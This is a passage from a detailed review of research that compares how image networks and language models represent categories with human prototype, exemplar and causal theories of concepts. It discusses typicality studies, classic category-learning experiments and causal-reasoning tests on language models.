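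The Italian sentence test is more susceptible to word-frequency effects because the probability of the whole sentence includes the probability of the item's name. A familiar name can make a sentence more probable whether or not the item is typical. Misra and colleagues avoided this by putting the item in the part of the sentence they gave the model and measuring only the probability of what followed.

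Their design also deals with part of the tokenisation problem. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, splits *ostrich* into "ostr" and "ich", and the second piece is almost certain once the first has appeared, which would inflate any probability that included it. For input embeddings, the average of the two fragments may contain little information about ostriches. Word2Vec and GloVe have a vector for each whole word, which may help to explain their higher correlations. But tokenisation can't explain all the differences between models, because BERT and Gemma both use about 1.65 tokens per item and BERT's typicality correlations are generally much higher.

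Bolik and colleagues' method collects features from all the pieces into which the model splits a word, so words with more pieces tend to overlap less with *bird*. If atypical birds have rarer and longer names, this should have produced a spurious positive correlation between typicality and overlap, but the observed correlations were near zero.

The choice of sentence can also affect the results. Shani and colleagues tried eight sentence frames, including "A typical ... would be", and chose "This is a ..." because it gave stable results. But they seem to have judged the frames by clustering, and a frame that separates categories well may not be good for measuring typicality. Roberts and colleagues note that people rarely write sentences as obvious as "A sparrow is a bird". This could make a language model less likely to complete the sentence that way for the most typical birds, so output tests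 could miss some of what the model has learned.

The ratings are about fifty years old. What people consider a typical toy or vehicle has probably changed since the 1970s, and the models learned largely from more recent text. Ratings for birds and fruit should have changed less. Collecting new ratings for the same items would show how much of the mismatch between models and ratings is due to the ratings' age.

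### Image networks

Image networks take photographs as input, which removes spelling and word frequency as confounds. *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments* (Inbar and Golan, 2025) describes a 2015 study in which Brenden Lake and colleagues reported that a classifier's confidence in an image's category correlates with people's typicality judgements. These confidence scores are also outputs, and as with the language models, low confidence does not necessarily mean low typicality.

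Later results varied. *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (Vemuri, Shah and Varma, 2024) describes an earlier test of the image network VGG-19 on birds, which found a nonsignificant correlation of only 0.32. The paper's own study compared eight language models with ten vision models, and Pedrotti and colleagues report that the language models came closer to human ratings across 27 categories. Training on images is evidently not enough to produce human-like typicality, perhaps because people's ratings also draw on what they know about an animal's habits or an object's use.

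*What is the doggest dog?* (Filus and Domańska, 2025) examines 42 image networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It extracts the most and least typical examples of a category according to the networks, called prototypes and anti-prototypes. A summary of the study describes the networks' perception of prototypes as human-like. But whenever images are given graded scores, some will score highest and others lowest, so the existence of such examples is not evidence for prototype theory. They are informative only to the extent that people also judge them to be the most and least typical. The highest-scoring dog could also be a caricature rather than an average dog.

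Inbar and Golan used a stricter test, based on an existing data set in which about 30 people per category had each picked the most and least typical of five images from the category. They kept 785 categories in which every image clearly belonged, so that doubts about membership would not affect the choices. They combined five image networks with three ways of turning vectors into typicality scores.

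The best combination predicted 15.3% of the choices. Guessing would predict 5%, since there are 20 possible pairs of most and least typical images. Predicting one person's choice from the other people's choices succeeded only 32.75% of the time, so the best combination's improvement over guessing was a little over a third as large as this human benchmark's.

Inbar and Golan also found that the scoring method that draws straight boundaries between categories classified images much more accurately than the other two, but was no better at predicting people's typicality choices. This makes sense if a classifier only needs to put each bird on the correct side of a boundary, since the bird's distance from that boundary may have little to do with how typical people think it is.

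### Odd numbers

Even if a network's responses closely matched human ratings, the match might be weak evidence about the structure of its concepts. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman made the corresponding argument about people in *What Some Concepts Might Not Be* (1983). They used Rosch's seven-point scale for categories with strict definitions, including odd numbers, even numbers and plane geometry figures. People rated 3 as a better odd number than 447 (about 1.6 against 3.7, where 1 is best), and were quicker to confirm that better examples belonged to their categories.

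When Armstrong and colleagues asked people whether some odd numbers are odder than others, they said no, but they still rated some, such as 3, as better examples than others, such as 447. People know a rule that decides whether any number is odd, so graded ratings are not enough to show that a concept is a prototype. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that typicality effects do not reveal a concept's structure. They considered the possibility that a concept has a core, such as a definition, and a separate procedure for recognising members quickly, which produces the typicality effects.

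The linguist George Lakoff replied in 1987 that they had attacked a view Rosch no longer held. By 1978, she had stated that typicality effects constrain theories of mental representation but do not amount to such a theory. Lakoff attributed the ratings to the way people build larger numbers out of the single digits, which therefore serve as reference points for the rest. On his account, the effect reflects how people understand numbers but does not show that they store an average odd number.

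In a later reply, published in 2013, the psychologist Gary Lupyan questioned whether people really use the definition. He reported that some educated adults classify 798 as odd and reject unusual triangles as triangles, even when they can state the rule and have unlimited time. If typicality affected only ratings and quick recognition, these errors should disappear when people have time to think. The errors suggest that resemblance influences the classification itself. For example, 798 may look like an odd number because it contains the odd digits 7 and 9. But people accept the correction as soon as someone points to the last digit, which is hard to explain if the concept consists only of resemblance.

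Typicality studies of networks could easily include a control based on Armstrong and colleagues' argument. Researchers could run the same test on birds and on odd numbers, using a model that reliably tells odd from even. For each item, they would record the probability of the category word and the strength of the best-matching feature, and compare both with human ratings. They would also need to account for word frequency, since 3 is far more common in text than 447.

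If the odd-number feature followed human typicality ratings as closely as the bird feature did, the correlation would be poor evidence that the bird feature stores a prototype or a set of examples, because a rule determines which numbers are odd. The correlation would be more informative if only the bird feature showed a gradient, because the gradient would then be limited to the category where resemblance matters.

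## Experiments that set prototype models against exemplar models

Prototype and exemplar theory both predict that people will find robins more typical than penguins, so psychologists cannot use typicality ratings to decide between them. Instead, they have designed artificial categories in which the items nearest the average are not the ones nearest the stored examples. Researchers have since run similar comparisons on the vectors inside neural networks and on the networks' choices.

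### The 5-4 design

The best-known design, from Medin and Schaffer's 1978 paper, is called 5-4 because category A has five training items and category B has four. Each item has four attributes, each with two possible values, written here as 1 and 0. In one version the items were schematic faces that differed in eye height, eye separation, nose length and mouth height.

| Category A | Category B |
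|---|---|
| 1110 | 1100 |
| 1010 | 0110 |
| 1011 | 0001 |
| 1101 | 0000 |
| 0111 | |

On every attribute, most members of A have a 1, so A's prototype is 1111. Psychologists usually take B's to be 0000.

The important comparison is between 1110 and 1010. They differ only on the second attribute, where 1110 has the value more typical of A. A prototype model therefore implies that 1110 is at least as easy to classify as 1010, whatever weight each attribute gets.

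An exemplar model can imply the opposite. The item 1010 differs by one attribute from two other members of A and by at least two from every member of B. 1110 differs by one attribute from one other member of A and two members of B. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3, the predicted probability of answering A is 0.85 for 1010 and 0.71 for 1110. Medin and Schaffer's participants made fewer errors on 1010 than on 1110.

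The psychologists J. David Smith and John Paul Minda objected that the design encourages people to memorise. In 2000, they reanalysed 30 data sets that used it. The categories are small and loosely structured, with an item sharing on average only about 2.8 of its four attributes with its own prototype and 1.2 with the other. People also see the same nine items repeatedly, so they may do better by learning them one by one. They could also use a third strategy, learning that a 1 on the first attribute means A and then memorising the two exceptions, 0111 and 1100.

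Smith and Minda had already tried a different structure in 1998, with 14 items of six attributes each. A prototype model fitted people's choices better than an exemplar model early in learning, but worse later.

Robert Nosofsky and Safa Zaki replied in 2002 that Smith and Minda had confused what people store with how consistently they respond. Someone whose memory favours A over B by 71 to 29 might still answer A nearly every time. An exemplar model can allow for this by raising the summed similarities to a power γ:

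P(A | x) = S_A(x)^γ / (S_A(x)^γ + S_B(x)^γ)

With γ = 3, the probabilities of 0.71 and 0.85 become 0.94 and 0.99. Nosofsky and Zaki found that an exemplar model with γ added could account for Smith and Minda's results, and that it predicted people's choices on new items better than prototype models did.

Other designs favour the prototype model. *Categorization*, a review of research on animals, illustrates one in which the training items form a shell around a prototype that the learner never sees. Suppose eight training items are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with c = 1 in the similarity formula. Their summed similarity is 2.94 at the centre and 2.93 halfway to one of the items, so an exemplar model predicts almost no difference. A prototype model predicts a larger one, because similarity to the prototype falls from 1 to 0.61. Smith reported in 2002 that people's responses to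 dot patterns fell too steeply with distance from the prototype for the exemplar model to explain. Zaki and Nosofsky replied that people could have learned the prototype during the test, because many of the test patterns clustered around it.

Neither side's preferred experimental design is neutral. A model's success on either one may depend as much on its response rule as on its account of what people store, and the same applies when the learner is a neural network.

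### Categories that no straight line separates

The simplest prototype model can only separate two categories with a straight line, or a flat surface in a space with more dimensions, no matter which prototypes we choose. This is because, by the earlier formula for squared distances, an input is closer to one prototype than to another exactly when a linear function of the input is positive.

The 5-4 categories fall within this limit. With weights of 2, 1, 2 and 2 on the four attributes, every member of A scores at least 4 and every member of B at most 3. The standard counterexample is "exclusive or", where A contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), and B contains (0, 1) and (1, 0). For any linear function f:

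f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) = f(0, 1) + f(1, 0)

If f were positive for both members of A and negative for both members of B, the left side would be positive and the right side negative, which is impossible. The two categories also have the same average, (0.5, 0.5). An exemplar model with city-block distance and c = 2 can still separate them, giving each item a 0.79 probability of belonging to its own category.

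People can learn some categories that a simple prototype model cannot. In a 1961 study by Roger Shepard and colleagues, the items differed in shape, size and colour. One task was an exclusive or on two of these attributes, which a simple prototype model cannot learn. In another, every member of a category shared at least two of three attributes with a prototype. *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues, 2024) quotes average human error rates for this type of experiment of 3.2% on the first task and 6.5% on the second, so people found the exclusive-or task easier. This is strong evidence against the prototype model for this task, but it doesn't establish that people stored examples, since they could have used a verbal rule such as "black triangles and white squares".

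The limit also depends on the space in which items are compared. Suppose a network's hidden layer adds a third number that is 1 when the first two match and 0 when they differ. The category averages are now (0.5, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0.5, 0), and a prototype model classifies all four items correctly. A network can therefore learn categories that no line separates in its input and still classify items by comparing them with prototypes in a later layer.

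### Fitting both models to people's choices

Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, compared the two models in several such spaces. They asked 2,570 people to sort 10,000 small photographs into ten categories, including bird, cat and ship, and collected 511,400 judgements, about 50 per image. People chose the official label 95% of the time and agreed unanimously on about a third of the images.

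Battleday and colleagues represented the images as points in a space using five kinds of description: the raw pixels, a hand-designed summary of local edges, the activations of a network trained without category labels, and the last-layer activations of two trained classifiers, AlexNet and DenseNet. They kept the networks fixed and fitted prototype and exemplar models to the human choices. The prototype models compared each image with one average per category, while the exemplar models compared it with 1,000 stored images per category.

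The fit depended far more on the space than on the model. Both kinds of model predicted people's answers well from the classifiers' activations and poorly from the other three spaces. Within each space, the better prototype models did about as well as the exemplar model. The best prototype model predicted people's second most common answer about 2 percentage points more often than the exemplar model did.

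Studies of this kind have reached different conclusions. *Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations* (2017) found that an exemplar model fitted best, with several prototype models close behind. In *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale* (2019), a preprint of the 2020 paper, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths concluded that prototype models outperformed exemplar models. In the published version they describe the two as comparable, which seems the safest conclusion.

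The successful "prototype models" were also more flexible than their name suggests. The plain version, which measures ordinary distance to each category's average, did worse than the classifiers' own output probabilities. The better versions weighted each dimension, with the weights fitted to human choices. The most flexible one had separate weights for each category, for a total of 4,560 in DenseNet's 456-dimensional space, about ten times as many as the exemplar model had. It can also produce curved category boundaries. The results changed little when Battleday and colleagues tested the models on images left out of the fitting and applied a penalty for extra parameters, but the most flexible model still relied on thousands of fitted weights in addition to the category averages.

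Simulations by Battleday and colleagues, using artificial categories of increasing complexity, help explain why exemplar models lost the advantage they had in the laboratory. In spaces with few dimensions, exemplar models outperformed prototype models on complex categories as the number of training examples grew. With many dimensions and many examples, the two kinds of model performed equally well. More dimensions provide more ways to separate the same categories with a flat boundary, so the prototype model's main weakness matters less. Laboratory studies mostly used a handful of dimensions, whereas the network spaces had hundreds.

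AlexNet and DenseNet also learned activations that a linear last layer could classify, which should favour prototype models. Battleday and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that prototype and exemplar models also tied on raw pixels and edge summaries. Both models fitted people badly on those inputs, however, which weakens the reply. Many of the disagreements between people may also reflect blur, because the photographs were enlarged from only 32 pixels wide. If so, the models were predicting people's doubt about what an image showed more than their judgements of how good an example it was.

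### Applying both rules to a language model

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used vectors from the language model Llama 3 70B. They gave the model a series of descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the matching word, and then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", followed only by an arrow. They recorded the vector at this final arrow, where the model was about to produce the word. With 24 examples, the model gave the right word 89% of the time.

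Xu and colleagues then used two rules to sort 962 of these concepts into 23 categories, such as animals and food. The prototype rule assigned each concept to the category with the nearest average, calculated without that concept. The exemplar rule compared each concept with each of the others individually. With 48 demonstrations, the prototype rule was right for 90.87% of concepts and the exemplar rule for 87.46%. On an earlier set of category labels for the same collection, the figures were 92.37% and 88.63%.

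The gap of 3.4 percentage points amounts to about 33 concepts. It varied little between runs, so it is probably not an accident of which demonstrations the model saw. But it could easily come from details of the rules. The exemplar rule was:

support(K) = average over members e of K of exp(−β × distance(x, e))

Xu and colleagues tried values of β from a millionth to 10,000 and kept 100, the most accurate. At that value, a neighbour that is closer by 0.1 counts about 22,000 times as much, so the result depends almost entirely on the nearest few concepts, and one odd neighbour can cause an error. At the lowest values, the rule compares average similarities. If similarity is a cosine and all vectors have the same length, average similarity is equivalent to similarity to the category's average, except that it favours compact categories. At low β, an exemplar rule that corrected for compactness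 could therefore give the same answers as the prototype rule.

The gap is good evidence that these categories form clusters whose averages are useful summaries, but poor evidence about what the language model stores. The image study has the same limitation. Battleday and colleagues scored their models against people's choices, and Xu and colleagues scored theirs against people's category labels, so neither study tested which rule the network itself uses. AlexNet and DenseNet classify images with learned weights, which may come to align with class averages, as they do in neural collapse. Llama was not categorizing anything in Xu and colleagues' experiment, and they caution that language models may not use these vectors when generating ordinary text.

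A more direct test would use the concepts on which the two rules disagree, of which there must be at least 33. Researchers could ask the language model to categorize each one and see which rule its answers match, including its errors.

### Networks as participants

Jagadish and colleagues came closer to this by giving a network the same tasks as people. They had Claude 2, a 2023 model from Anthropic, write about 10,000 small category-learning problems, such as telling healthy from unhealthy foods by their sodium, fat and protein. They trained a small transformer to categorize the items in such problems one at a time, using the earlier items and their correct categories. Its weights stayed fixed after training, so it could learn a new category only from the examples in its input.

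Jagadish and colleagues then ran this network on Smith and Minda's 1998 task and fitted prototype and exemplar models to its choices. The exemplar model fitted better from the second block of 56 trials onward, and its advantage grew. People's choices had favoured the prototype model for the first five blocks. A second network with the same architecture had been trained on artificial problems that always had a linear boundary, and both models fitted its choices about equally well throughout. The exemplar model's advantage therefore depended on the training problems, not on the transformer architecture alone. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, describe the same pattern, with neither model clearly fitting the first network's strategy better at the start.

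The exemplar model's growing advantage is less informative than it seems, because Smith and Minda's categories have no linear boundary and a simple prototype model must therefore get some items wrong. Any learner that eventually classifies every item correctly will look increasingly like an exemplar model, even if it has learned a rule with exceptions. For example, when Jagadish and colleagues gave Claude 2 the task directly, its choices matched the exemplar model completely after the second block, perhaps only because it learned the items so fast.

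Performance on new items is more revealing. Jagadish and colleagues also used a 2002 experiment by Mark Johansen and Thomas Palmeri, in which people learned the nine items of the 5-4 design and then classified the seven remaining combinations. The first network favoured the same category as people on six of the seven and was at chance on the other. The second put six of the seven mostly in category B. The first network is therefore the better model of people here, but Jagadish and colleagues did not report which of the two theories better explains its answers to the new items.

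Researchers can also build prototypes into a network on purpose. In *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning*, Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths (2024) trained networks to compress and rebuild images without category labels. They made some of the networks organise their internal space around a fixed number of learned prototypes. On handwritten digits, the prototypes looked like blurred digits, and images of the same digit formed clearer clusters than in an ordinary network. With 20 prototypes, each of the ten digits had at least one. Networks like these would make a useful control, because a method for detecting prototypes should find them here before anyone trusts it on a language model.

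### Examples in the context and examples from training

When the small transformer learned a category, all the examples were in its context (the text or data a model can access while producing an answer), so attention could compare a new item with each of them directly. By contrast, each training example slightly changed weights that the network also used for every other example, and usually left no separate record. Language models can reproduce some passages word for word, so they store some sequences in recoverable form, but this doesn't show that they store every description of a robin they were trained on.

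Stephanie Chan and colleagues compared the two sources of information in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022). They showed transformers some combinations of attributes and tested them on a held-out combination. For example, suppose red circles and red squares belong to A, and blue circles belong to B. A learner that classifies by colour alone will put a blue square in B. For an exemplar model, the blue square shares its colour with a member of B and its shape with a member of A. If each mismatch again multiplies similarity by 0.3, the probability of B is 0.43.

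The transformers followed the rule completely when the information came from training, but they behaved like exemplar models when it came from the context, even though their training had favoured neither strategy. Chan and colleagues removed this exemplar tendency by first training the transformers on sequences that required rules. They also found that models trained on ordinary language used rules from the context more often, especially the larger models.

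The experiment compared exemplar-based with rule-based generalisation and did not test for prototypes. In the example above, a prototype model also gives the answer B, because the blue square is slightly closer to the blue circle than to the average of the two red shapes. Rule-like generalisation from the weights is therefore evidence against an exemplar account of what the network learns in training, but is compatible with a prototype account.

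The later paper *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) argues that transformers trained on arithmetic relied on similar cases from their training, which is exemplar-like behaviour from weights. This changed when models were trained to follow, step by step, rules of addition written into the input. After training on numbers of up to five digits, they could add numbers of up to twelve. A model's strategy therefore depends on the task and the form of the training data, as well as on whether the information comes from the weights or the input.

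*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) examines small transformers that predict sequences produced by random processes, and compares their predictions with those of ideal strategies. A memorising strategy uses the context to identify which of the training processes produced the sequence, then predicts from stored information about that process. A generalising strategy estimates the pattern from the context alone. Which strategy a transformer matches depends on how many processes were in the training data and how long it has been trained. In the memorising case, the transformer uses the context to retrieve information from its weights, so even good use of examples in a prompt may depend on stored knowledge.

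Xu and colleagues found a related effect in Llama 3 70B. They put a description in the context with a wrong label, such as a random letter, and then asked about the same description. With no other demonstrations, the model copied the wrong label, as an exemplar model would. As they added correct demonstrations for other concepts, it gave the right word more often. An exemplar model that relied only on similarity between descriptions would have kept copying the wrong label, because the identical description was still the closest match. Llama evidently inferred from the other demonstrations what kind of answer to give, and took the answer itself from its weights.

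Researchers studying a bird feature should test the effect of examples in the prompt separately from what the network learned in training. If a prompt lists ten birds and the feature then responds more strongly to an eleventh, the increase may come from attention to the list. It would be weak evidence about whether the feature came to represent an average bird during training.

### What the weights store

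Felix Hill (2024) proposes in *Why transformers are obviously good models of language* that transformers learn prototypes, among other things, during training. On his account, a word's input embedding reflects its prototypical meaning, and later layers combine it with the meanings of surrounding words to produce the meaning in context. The proposal has some intuitive support because the network uses the same embedding every time a word appears, so training has to fit a single vector to all the word's uses.

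However, the embedding of *bird* summarises how people use the word, not birds themselves. The embedding of *bat* covers both the animal and the sports equipment, and may be typical of neither. Hill also suggests that different kinds of bird would all be centred on the embedding of *bird*. If so, typical birds should lie closest to it, but Shani and colleagues found only a weak tendency for them to do so in the input embeddings of most language models. Their result for Word2Vec fits Hill's proposal better. Hill interprets the architecture but reports no experiment, and on present evidence the interpretation works better for word meanings than for categories of things.

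Misra and Kim (2023), in *Abstraction via exemplars?*, studied how a network processes unfamiliar words. They built on an experiment in which BERT learned an invented noun from the sentence "I saw a wug run" and an invented adjective from a sentence about a book that was "very dax". Only the embeddings of the new words could change. Afterwards, BERT usually predicted the right one of the two words in new sentences. Misra and Kim found that during learning, the embedding of *wug* moved toward those of known nouns and that of *dax* toward those of known adjectives.

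They then created embeddings for new words without any learning. They reduced BERT's embeddings to two dimensions, picked random points from the regions occupied by known nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs, and used these points to create the new embeddings. BERT's accuracy in choosing between two such words ranged from 70% for adjectives and verbs to 93% for adjectives and adverbs, compared with 50% by chance. An embedding in the noun region was thus enough for BERT to treat a word as a noun.

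Misra and Kim describe this result as abstraction that arises from encoded exemplars. But a prototype account predicts much the same result, because a random point in the noun region is close to some known nouns and also fairly close to the average noun. An experiment could separate the two accounts by placing new words near an unusual noun far from the average, or in a spot near the average with no known noun close by.

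The disagreement is partly about definitions. In 2020, the psychologist Ben Ambridge argued that people learn language by storing only exemplars, not abstractions. Kyle Mahowald, George Kachergis and Michael Frank replied with the commentary *What counts as an exemplar model, anyway?* In his reply to his critics, Ambridge described abstractions made of exemplars. Misra and Kim place networks such as BERT between storing only exemplars and storing only abstractions, because their weights keep a compressed form of the training examples rather than individual copies.

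An exemplar model is more usefully defined as one in which particular examples still have their own effect after learning. Learning from examples is too broad a criterion, because it would include every trained network and even a program that computes an average and deletes the data. The kernel formula for trained networks is also too broad. Under the narrower definition, an exemplar model predicts that a network should treat an item from its training data differently from a new item equally close to the category's average.

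### People can use both

Psychologists have used this prediction to look for both kinds of representation in the same people. In *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* (2020), Bowman and colleagues taught people two species of cartoon animal that varied on eight attributes. Every training animal differed from its species' prototype on exactly two of them. The tests included these animals and new ones that differed from their prototype on zero to three attributes.

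During learning, accuracy fell with distance from the prototype, as a prototype model predicts. But among animals that differed from the prototype in two attributes, people classified 83% of the familiar ones correctly and 77% of the new ones, whereas a pure prototype model predicts no difference. In the final test, the advantage for familiar animals was no longer statistically significant. By then, the prototype model fit better for 66% of participants, and for most of the others neither model was clearly better.

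Brain scans taken during the learning phase showed a similar mixture. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the hippocampus tracked each animal's similarity to the prototypes, but not significantly more than its similarity to the training animals. Activity in the inferior frontal gyrus and the lateral parietal cortex tracked similarity to the training animals, and did so significantly more than similarity to the prototypes. The evidence for specialised regions is therefore stronger for exemplars than for prototypes.

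People also differ in which model fits them best. *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events* reports that a prototype model best fitted 41 of 71 people and an exemplar model 14, although they had been trained to remember specific combinations of animals and scenes. For another 15, neither model did reliably better than chance.

A network could contain both kinds of representation too, perhaps in different layers or different features. Bowman and colleagues' design would work well for networks, because researchers can control what a small network sees in training. They could train it on animals that all lie at the same distance from a prototype, find the features that respond to each species, and measure how strongly those features activate for familiar and new animals at that distance. A consistently stronger response to the familiar animals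 would mean that particular training examples still affect the feature. If the response were equally strong for both and grew with closeness to the unseen prototype, a stored average would be the simpler explanation.

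## Behavioural tests for causal and explanatory knowledge

A network can classify new birds by comparing them with an average bird or with stored birds. Both methods rely on similarity, so Murphy and Medin's 1985 argument about what makes two things count as similar applies to both.

### Murphy and Medin's argument

Any two things share countless properties. A robin and a brick both weigh less than a tonne, less than two tonnes, and so on. If similarity were just the number of shared properties, everything would be about equally similar to everything else. To compare things usefully, someone has to select the properties that matter and weight them.

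Changing the weights given to different features can make almost any two things count as similar or dissimilar. In *Précis of Semantic Cognition*, the psychologists Rogers and McClelland (2007) give the example of a zebra and a barber pole, which are very similar if having stripes gets enough weight. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that "A is similar to B" means nothing until one says in what respects.

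One fixed set of weights wouldn't help, because the same property matters for some categories and not for others. Being white seems important to a polar bear but not to a refrigerator. Linear networks resolve this circularity between weights and groupings by learning them together. Murphy and Medin concluded that similarity is at least as much a consequence of a category's coherence as a cause of it. On their view, people's causal knowledge determines which properties count. Wings, feathers and hollow bones matter for birds because they help to explain flight.

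Medin later softened this conclusion. In *Respects for similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) argued that the process of comparing two things can determine the respects in which people compare them. If so, similarity is less arbitrary than the argument requires, and people can select some of these respects without a theory.

Training on which attributes occur together can explain a good deal about a network feature's weights, as the coherence threshold for linear networks showed. To test whether causal knowledge also affects the weights, researchers need cases where judgements based on causal knowledge would differ from those based on similarity.

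### When theory and similarity disagree

In Frank Keil's 1989 experiments, children heard about a raccoon that ended up looking like a skunk. Some heard that it was wearing a skunk costume, others that someone had dyed it black and painted a stripe down its back, and a third group that an injection early in life had made it grow up looking and smelling like a skunk. All the children then saw the same picture of a skunk. The youngest tended to call the animal a skunk whichever story they had heard. Older children tended to do so only if the change seemed biological, as with the injection.

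The picture was the same in every condition, so its resemblance to skunks cannot explain why the older children's answers varied. Keil also tested artefacts. In a version from JoVE, which publishes filmed demonstrations of experiments, doctors cut the handle and spout off a coffeepot, make a window in it and fill it with bird food. According to JoVE, children are expected to accept readily that an artefact has become something else but to resist this for animals, a difference that similarity alone does not explain.

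In a different kind of test, published in 1989, Lance Rips asked people about a round object three inches across, a size between a large coin and a small pizza. People tended to say that it was more similar to the coin but more likely to be a pizza, because they knew that coins come in fixed sizes while pizzas vary.

This shows that people don't always put an object in the category they find it most similar to. It is weaker evidence for theories, because a record of how much sizes vary is enough to give the same answer, as with watermelons and basketballs. Suppose coins average 2.4 cm across with a standard deviation of 0.1, and pizzas average 30 cm with a standard deviation of 8. An object of 7.6 cm is much closer to the average coin in centimetres, but it is 52 standard deviations from it and only 2.8 from the average pizza. The effect also seems fragile. Edward Smith and Steven Sloman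 reported in 1994 that they reproduced it with Rips's descriptions only when people had to think aloud.

Woo-kyoung Ahn's experiments test how people weight the features of a category. In *Causal status as a determinant of feature centrality*, Ahn and colleagues (2000) propose that people treat a cause as more central to a category than its effect. For example, an imaginary animal called a Rooban eats sweet fruit, which gives it sticky feet, which let it climb trees. If the proposal is right, a Rooban that doesn't eat sweet fruit should seem a worse Rooban than one that doesn't climb trees, even if both properties are equally common. A prototype model that sets weights by frequency would give the two properties equal weight.

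### Categories built from causal links

Bob Rehder's *Causal Categorization with Bayes Nets* proposes that people judge whether an item belongs to a category by how likely the category's causal links are to have produced the item's combination of attributes. Rehder expressed this as a formula and tested it on 108 students, using invented categories such as Lake Victoria Shrimp. Each category had four typical attributes, which an item could have or lack.

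A third of the students learned only the attributes, another third also learned that each of the first three attributes can cause the fourth, and the rest learned that the first attribute causes the other three. For the shrimp, the explanation of a causal link might be that a large amount of a neurotransmitter produces a long-lasting flight response because the signal to the muscles lasts longer. The students then rated all sixteen possible items from 0 to 100 without having seen any examples of the category.

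These are five of the items, with a 1 for each typical attribute an item has:

| Item | Causes present | Effect present | Rating by students who learned only the attributes | Rating by students who learned the causal links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1011 | 2 | Yes | 67.2 | 75.7 |
| 1110 | 3 | No | 72.2 | 33.8 |
| 0000 | 0 | No | 70.7 | 70.0 |
| 0001 | 0 | Yes | 67.0 | 26.3 |
| 1111 | 3 | Yes | 75.6 | 91.0 |

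The items 1011 and 1110 each have three of the four typical attributes. Students who learned only the attributes rated the two items about the same. Students who also learned the causal links rated 1110 less than half as high as 1011, because 1110 has all three causes but lacks the effect they should have produced.

Rehder's model needs three probabilities, whose letters have new meanings here. Each cause is present with probability c, a cause that is present produces the effect with probability m, and something unmentioned produces the effect with probability b. The two likelihoods are:

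P(1011) = c² (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − m)² (1 − b)]

P(1110) = c³ × (1 − m)³ (1 − b)

The part in square brackets is the probability that at least one of the two causes, or something unmentioned, produces the effect. In the second line, all three causes and anything unmentioned must fail to produce it. With the average values that Rehder fitted to the students' ratings (c = 0.522, m = 0.325, b = 0.280), the likelihoods are 0.088 and 0.031, so the first item is nearly three times as likely as the second.

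A prototype model could explain this pair by giving the fourth attribute more weight than the second, but it can't explain the last four rows of the table. Adding the effect to an item with no causes lowered its rating from 70.0 to 26.3, while adding it to an item with all three causes raised the rating from 33.8 to 91.0. If every attribute adds a fixed amount, adding the effect must change both ratings by the same amount, whatever the weights are. An exemplar model can handle combinations, but it relies on stored examples, and these students had none.

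One could defend an additive model by giving it extra attributes, such as "the first cause and the effect agree". Rehder answers that these attributes treat a causal link as the same in both directions and miss how the links combine. When the effect was present, the average rating rose from 26.3 with no causes to 56.8 with one, 73.8 with two and 91.0 with three. The first cause made the most difference because one cause is enough to explain the effect.

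Rehder's results also limit Ahn's proposal that causes matter more than effects. Students gave the most weight to the cause when one attribute caused three others, but to the effect when three attributes caused one. The whole pattern of causal links therefore seems to predict an attribute's importance better than whether it is a cause.

The four ratings give a simple measure of sensitivity to causal links. It is the change in rating from adding the effect when all causes are present, minus the change from adding it when none are. This comes to 57.2 − (−43.7) = 100.9 for students who knew the links and 3.4 − (−3.7) = 7.1 for the others. Researchers could calculate the same measure from a language model's ratings, or from a feature's value before the cut-off.

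### The same kinds of test on language models

Published tests on language models seem to have focused on causal inference and induction, and much less on transformed animals or on whether causes outweigh effects. Keil's raccoon story would be a poor test because psychology textbooks describe both the story and the usual answers. A better version would use two invented species and keep the final description the same word for word, changing only how the animal came to look that way. A model could not then answer correctly just by repeating a memorised raccoon story.

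The closest counterpart to Rehder's experiment uses two causes instead of three. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) gave four language models the questions that 48 students had answered in an earlier study by Rehder and Michael Waldmann. In one story, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. Each question states whether some of these three conditions are present and asks how likely another is to be present, on a scale from 0 to 100.

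The most informative questions test for explaining away. Suppose high urbanisation and low interest in religion can each cause high mobility in a society. If a society has high mobility, learning that it has little interest in religion should make high urbanisation less likely, because the mobility already has an explanation. Let each cause be present half the time, independently of the other, and produce high mobility with probability 0.8, while other factors produce it with probability 0.1. Given high mobility, the probability of high urbanisation is then 0.89 if people are religious and 0.54 if they aren't. Someone who only knew that urbanisation and irreligion both go with mobility might instead expect each to make the other more likely.

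GPT-4o explained away most strongly, followed by Claude 3 Opus and then the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did the opposite, judging that one cause made the other more likely. Dettki and colleagues fitted a four-parameter causal model to the answers. Its predictions correlated with the answers at 0.89 for Claude, 0.88 for GPT-4o, 0.78 for the students, 0.73 for GPT-3.5 and 0.67 for Gemini. So Claude and GPT-4o followed a consistent causal structure more closely than the students did.

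The models might have drawn on what they learned about cities and religion in training. Some versions of each story therefore reversed the direction of a variable so that, for example, high urbanisation caused low mobility. A model that relied only on a link learned in training would get some versions wrong. The models' answers still varied more between stories than the students' did, which suggests that the models used some prior knowledge.

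Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, used a stronger control on more than 20 models. They replaced the variables with random ten-character strings, so a prompt might say that high "u8jzPde0Ig" causes weak "epfJBd0Kh8". No model can have read about these variables, so it has to use the links stated in the prompt. In other versions, the researchers added irrelevant sentences. They also compared immediate answers with answers given after step-by-step reasoning.

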